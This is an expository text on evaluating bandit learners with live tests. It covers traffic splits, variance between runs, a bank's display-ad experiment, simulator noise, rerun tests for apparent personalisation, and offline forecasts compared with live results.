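Companies often try a new prediction model on a small percentage of traffic first. Abensur and colleagues warn that this is counterproductive for a learner, because less traffic means it learns less. The table shows the effect for the learner that flips a coin for its first 1,000 visitors and then settles on the better banner for each kind of visitor. The site has 10,000 visitors, and the control is the current system, which has a click rate of 9.8%.

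| Share of visitors given to the learner | Learner's click rate | Gain over the control, in points | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0% | −1.8 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 9.5% | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 10.4% | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 10.6% | +0.8 | 0.7 |
| 100%, no test | 10.7% | +0.9 | – |

With 10% of the visitors, the learner never leaves the phase in which it chooses actions by coin flip. The test would show a large loss, even though the learner beats the current system when it gets all the visitors.

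None of these tests is precise enough either. A test that splits visitors evenly would need about 29,000 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If possible, the test should run until the learner has seen as many cases as it would in deployment. If there are too few visitors for that, the operator can train the learner on earlier data before the test, as Alves and colleagues did in their simulations, but the result then applies only to a learner that starts the same way.

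Two fixed rules are easier to compare because we can leave out the visitors they treat identically. "Show A to everyone" and "show B to new visitors and A to returning ones" differ only for new visitors, so including returning visitors just adds noise. With 5,000 visitors in each group, the difference between the average click rates has a standard error of 0.59 points. Comparing only the new visitors, and halving the difference because they are half of the traffic, reduces the standard error to 0.36 points. This doesn't carry over easily to a learner, because its choice for a visitor in the control group would depend on what it had learned by then.

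Late outcomes lengthen a test, so if purchases take up to 30 days to arrive, a test with two weeks of traffic takes 44 days to read. A learner can train on a faster signal, but the operator should still judge the test by the true outcome. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* gives a simulated example in which the fast signal and the true outcome were strongly correlated across users (0.77), but the five actions ranked in opposite orders on the two measures. A policy that maximised the fast signal did 50% worse on the true outcome than choosing at random.

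### One run is one draw

A live test of a learner usually contains one run of that learner. Suppose 12% of visitors click banner A when shown it, and 8% click banner B. The learner chooses between the banners by coin flip for the first 200 visitors, then shows the one that did better to the other 9,800. In about 17% of runs it settles on B, and its click rate over all 10,000 visitors is then about 8.0%, instead of about 12.0% in the other runs. The learner's value, which is its average click rate over all runs, is 11.3%.

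The usual standard error for 10,000 visitors at these rates is about 0.3 percentage points, but the standard deviation of the click rate between runs is about 1.5 points. An ordinary 95% interval would run from about 11.3% to 12.6% after a typical good run and from about 7.5% to 8.6% after a typical bad one. Such intervals would contain the learner's value in only about 37% of runs.

Praharaj and colleagues demonstrate the problem for two common learners. They ran Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy 20,000 times for 100 rounds each, on three actions with average rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. For each run they computed the usual t-statistic, the gap between the observed average and the true value divided by its standard error. The statistic did not follow the expected distribution for either learner, and relying on that distribution can produce far too many false positives.

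The ordinary interval is still a rough guide to what the learner gained in the run that took place. That may be enough for a company that plans to keep the learner running with what it has learned, but not for one that wants to start the same algorithm afresh on another site. Several remedies exist for the second case.

The operator can divide the learner's traffic among several independent learners and compute the interval from how much their averages differ. With ten learners of 1,000 visitors each, the interval in this example would be about ±1.1 percentage points. However, it would describe a learner that sees only 1,000 visitors, whose value is 11.0%. Ten learners is also a small sample. In about 15% of such tests, none of them would settle on B, and the interval would be too narrow.

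Health apps sometimes provide such repetitions. HeartSteps ran a separate learner for each user, while Oralytics trained one learner on everybody's data to try to speed up learning. When Trella and colleagues reran the Oralytics trial in a simulator fitted to its data, the shared learner reached an average brushing score of 69.7 seconds, only slightly above the 69.4 seconds for separate learners.

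Other remedies use a single run. Bandit Simulation for Inference simulates additional runs using the rates estimated from the actual one. Some methods give valid intervals for learners whose choice probabilities change smoothly with the data, a condition that excludes standard Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy. The operator can also freeze the learner's final rule and test that. Ordinary intervals are then valid, but the test no longer measures the reward the learner earned or lost while learning.

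### A bank's display advertising

Schwartz, Bradlow and Fader (2017), in *Customer Acquisition via Display Advertising Using Multi-Armed Bandit Experiments*, tested a learner with a large US retail bank that was advertising savings accounts. The campaign ran for 62 days in the summer of 2012 and displayed more than 750 million ads. There were four ad designs in three sizes. The bank had already bought the space, so the learner decided only which design to show in each placement, meaning each combination of website and ad size. The four designs and 133 placements made 532 cells.

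The learner received a random 80% of the ad displays, and the control divided the other 20% equally among the four designs. The learner used Thompson sampling with a partial pooling model, which estimated the designs' effects separately for each website but pulled the estimates for websites with little data towards the average. It changed its allocation about once a week. Both groups used equal allocation in the first week, so that week's results showed how alike the groups were at the start.

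The learner acquired customers at a rate 8% higher than the control, or about 240 extra customers for every 3,000 the control acquired. The bank had already paid for the space, so these customers added no cost.

Despite the large number of ads, the size of the gain is uncertain because very few people who saw one applied for an account. The published totals contain 3,362 applications, or conversions. If the ads were split 80/20 between the learner and the control, and the learner's conversion rate was 8% higher, about 2,730 conversions would have come from the learner and 630 from the control. An ordinary 95% interval for the gain would then be about −1% to +18%, without accounting for variation between runs. The interval is approximate because Schwartz and colleagues rescaled the conversion figures by a small factor at the bank's request.

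An even split would have reduced the standard error from about 4.8 points to 3.8. But the bank would have gained roughly 75 fewer customers, because more people would have seen the control's ads.

### Simulating the campaign afterwards

Schwartz and colleagues then simulated the campaign to find out how other learners would have done. They set each cell's true conversion rate to the rate observed across both groups and ran each policy 100 times. The learner they had tested also gained 8% in the simulation, which they took as support for the other results. In the table, "separate" means the policy treated each placement as its own bandit problem, and "pooled" means it combined the data from all placements.

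| Policy in the simulation | Gain over equal allocation |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, pooled | 3% |
| Thompson sampling, partial pooling (the learner tested live) | 8% |
| Thompson sampling, separate | 10% |
| Equal allocation for one or two weeks, then the best design, separate | 10% |
| Epsilon-greedy, separate | 13% |
| Gittins index, separate | 13% |
| Greedy, separate | 14% |
| UCB-tuned, separate | 14% |
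| Oracle that knows the simulated rates | 36% |

The Gittins index is a score that gives the optimal choice in a simpler version of the bandit problem, and UCB-tuned is a version of UCB that adjusts its margin to how much the outcomes vary. The simpler learners appear to beat the one the bank used, but only the 8% figure came from a live test. Schwartz and colleagues warned that their design may favour the separate policies, because the simulation itself uses separate rates with no relation between placements.

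Noise in the observed rates makes this worse. The 532 cells had 3,362 conversions, an average of 6.3 per cell, and 200 cells had none. A count that averages 6.3 has a standard deviation of about 2.5, or 40% of the average.

Suppose the four designs work equally well in some placement, with 6.3 expected conversions each. The highest of the four observed counts will average about 9.0, which is 42% too high. The simulator treats that excess as real, so an oracle would gain 42% in the simulation, although no policy could gain anything with real customers.

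A learner gets part of the same false gain. Suppose it splits the ads equally among the four designs for the first fifth of the campaign, roughly the share displayed in the first week, and then shows only the design with the most simulated conversions. The chosen design's rate would be about 17% above the average of the four, so the learner would appear to gain 14% over the whole campaign.

Across all placements the false gains would be smaller, because conversions were concentrated in a few large placements where the observed rates are more reliable. If expected conversions vary between placements just enough to leave 200 cells empty, the false gain is roughly 30% for the oracle and 10% for the learner that settles after one week. The simulated gains were 36% and 10%, so noise alone could account for most of them. This calculation is rough, since it assumes equal numbers of displays for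 each design and relies on the rescaled counts.

Partial pooling makes a learner less sensitive to some of this noise, because random differences between designs have no consistent pattern across websites. A learner that treats each placement separately exploits those differences fully, which improves its results in this simulator. Separate learners may still be better, because websites also differ in real ways, but the simulation can't establish that. Shrinking the observed rates before simulating would make the comparison fairer, and a live test would settle which approach is better.

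The agreement between the simulated 8% and the live 8% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulated rates came from the same campaign that produced the live result, and the live result has a wide margin of error.

The simulations also included learners that maximised clicks, which are much more common than conversions. They acquired up to 12% fewer customers than learners that maximised conversions, and click and conversion rates were almost uncorrelated across the 532 cells. Part of the 12% gap may be a false gain that the conversion learners made by fitting noise in the conversion rates, so the size of the gap is uncertain too.

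### Testing whether apparent learning is chance

After a trial, the team can plot the learner's estimates over time. A steady trend looks like learning, but a learner's random choices can produce one by chance. *Did we personalize?* introduced a way to check this, using the data from HeartSteps:

1. Choose a measurable sign of learning, such as how often the learner predicted that an activity suggestion would help a user.
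2. Fit a model to each user's data, then remove the effect of suggestions from it. Keep the user's recorded contexts and the part of each outcome that the model does not explain.
3. Run the learner from the beginning in this world 500 times.
4. Compare the sign of learning in the real trial with its distribution across the reruns.

The measure in step 1 was the share of days on which the learner predicted a benefit from suggestions. The team counted a user as apparently personalised if that share was at least 90% or at most 10%, which was true of 18 of the 63 users with enough data. Suggestions had no effect in the reruns, yet about 20% of them produced a more extreme count, so the count alone could easily be due to chance.

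The learner had predicted a benefit for 17 of the 18 users, more than in any of the 500 reruns. The reruns contained more users with no predicted benefit, and combining the two groups had hidden the difference. The team also compared each of the 18 users with their own reruns, and 13 had patterns that chance would rarely produce.

The same method tested which features of the context the learner had used. For 39 of 60 users, more than in any rerun, the learner predicted different benefits depending on how variable the user's recent activity had been. Location also passed the test. App engagement failed, because only 4 of 43 users showed a consistent difference, fewer than in the reruns. The designers had expected engagement to matter, so the result gave them a reason to reconsider how they measured it.

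Trella and colleagues applied the method to the 72 Oralytics participants with usable data. They defined 16 situations by time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the participant had opened the app the day before. For each one, they reran the learner 500 times in a world where prompts had no advantage in that situation, and tracked the learner's predicted advantage divided by its uncertainty. They highlight three:

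| Situation | What the learner appeared to learn | Comparison with the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, poor brushing, few recent prompts, app not opened | Prompts help | Probably real |
| Morning, nearly ideal brushing, more recent prompts, app opened | Prompts do not help | Probably real |
| Morning, poor brushing, more recent prompts, app not opened | Prompts help | Probably chance |

In the third situation, the learner's estimate rose through the trial and looked convincing on a graph, but the reruns produced very similar curves.

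The method applies only to learners that randomise, and its reruns depend on a model fitted to the trial's own data. Both analyses included only users who had the learner, so neither can show that people walked more or brushed better than they would have under another policy. The Oralytics team planned a randomised controlled trial as the next phase.

### Forecasts beside live results

The best evidence about offline forecasts comes from teams that publish a forecast and then a live result for the same policy, but few do. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026), for example, reports a live result but no forecast, because the team considered offline comparison infeasible. In a test that lasted almost two weeks and used 30% of the traffic, divided evenly, a LinUCB learner that reordered sections of a shopping page raised the click rate on the web by 4.9%. The team's view is reasonable for logs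 from a fixed ordering like the control's, but randomizing a small share of traffic would have made a forecast possible.

*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) reports both a forecast and the result of a field experiment. An online tutoring system chose what help to give students who had answered a question wrongly, such as a hint, a paragraph of text or a definition. For several months, the team had the system choose at random. From the logged data, they learned the best kind of help for each question, then estimated the value of this rule on practice sessions they had not used to learn it. They then tested the rule live against random choice. The live test in biology ran from 5 to 13 April 2023 and included about 62,000 practice sessions.

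The table adds the results of the Swiss refugee trial. Gains are in percentage points.

| Policy and outcome | Forecast gain | Live gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring: correct on the second attempt | 11.3 (from 55.1% to 66.4%) | 9.8 (from 58.5% to 68.3%) |
| Tutoring: ten correct answers in the session | 0.7 (from 82.0% to 82.7%) | 3.6 (from 67.6% to 71.2%) |
| Swiss refugees placed in 2022 and 2023: share of months employed | 3.0 | 3.9 |
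| Swiss refugees placed in 2020 and 2021: share of months employed | A gain | Indistinguishable from zero |

The forecast for second attempts was good, with a live gain 13% smaller than predicted. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the offline estimate averages over individual requests for help, on questions with plenty of data, while the live figure averages over sessions. The uniformly random log had about 3.3 million relevant records for biology, so the forecast needed neither a reward model nor large weights.

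The forecast for whole sessions was much too low, probably because it measured the effect of one better piece of help in sessions where the rest was still random. In the live test, the rule chose all the help in a session, so the benefits could add up. The bandit assumption that each action affects only its own case fails here, which led to the low forecast.

The team also estimated offline whether personalising the help to each student would beat giving everyone the best help for the question. Personalisation significantly improved second attempts for only three of about 7,500 kinds of help. They concluded that improving the help itself would probably be more useful than learning more complex rules.

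The policies in both cases did not learn during the test, so neither case tested forecasts of the reward a learner earns while learning. Yahoo! tested such forecasts by comparing replay with live learners, but its data are from 2009 and 2010. Alves and colleagues say live experiments would help show how reliable it is to base deployment decisions on offline evidence.

### What live tests cost and miss

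Every live test gives some people the worse policy. In the tutoring test, about 31,500 biology sessions used random help. At the measured difference of 3.6 points, roughly 1,100 more of them would have succeeded with the learned rule. The bank gave up about 50 customers by keeping a control group. These losses are modest, but similar losses in medicine may be unacceptable.

In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) reviews the field and finds that many policies have been developed from past records but few have been tested on new patients. Zhao recommends increasing exposure in stages, from a silent trial to limited decision support and then controlled trials. In a silent trial, the system makes recommendations that nobody acts on, which reveals technical failures and unusual recommendations without affecting care. If clinicians can overrule the system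 in a later trial, the results reflect the joint policy of clinicians and system, so the team should record every override.

Detecting a small effect on a rare outcome takes a lot of traffic. Based on the published totals, the bank would have needed about two and a half times as many ad displays to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8% gain with its 80/20 split. Even a company with enough traffic for one such test may not have enough to compare ten learners.

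A live result also may not hold outside the test period. Schwartz and colleagues assumed that each conversion rate stayed constant for 62 days and found this reasonable, but they could not test whether it would hold in another season or campaign. The pandemic affected the Swiss refugee trial in a way that would not have shown up in a test in any single year. Zhao adds that deployment itself changes conditions, because users learn to anticipate the system and staff change how they work. Keeping a small random control group after launch lets the operator notice when the gain disappears.

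Interference between cases can bias the comparison in either direction. The bank randomized ad displays rather than people, so the same person could see ads from both groups. Schwartz and colleagues had no data on individuals, so they could not check for this, but they thought it unlikely to change which designs performed best. When two groups compete for the same stock or places, a learner can appear to gain by taking them from the control group, and the gain disappears once the learner serves everyone. The Swiss trial avoided this by giving each group its own quotas.

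Short tests miss slow effects. The tutoring test measured success within a practice session, and that success may not last until the exam. The effect of HeartSteps suggestions faded over time, so a one-week test would have overstated their long-run benefit. A short test can also understate the benefit of a learning algorithm, because one that would recover its early losses over a year may still be behind after two weeks. A simulator can extend the forecast to later months, but that part of the forecast depends on assumptions that the live test did not check.
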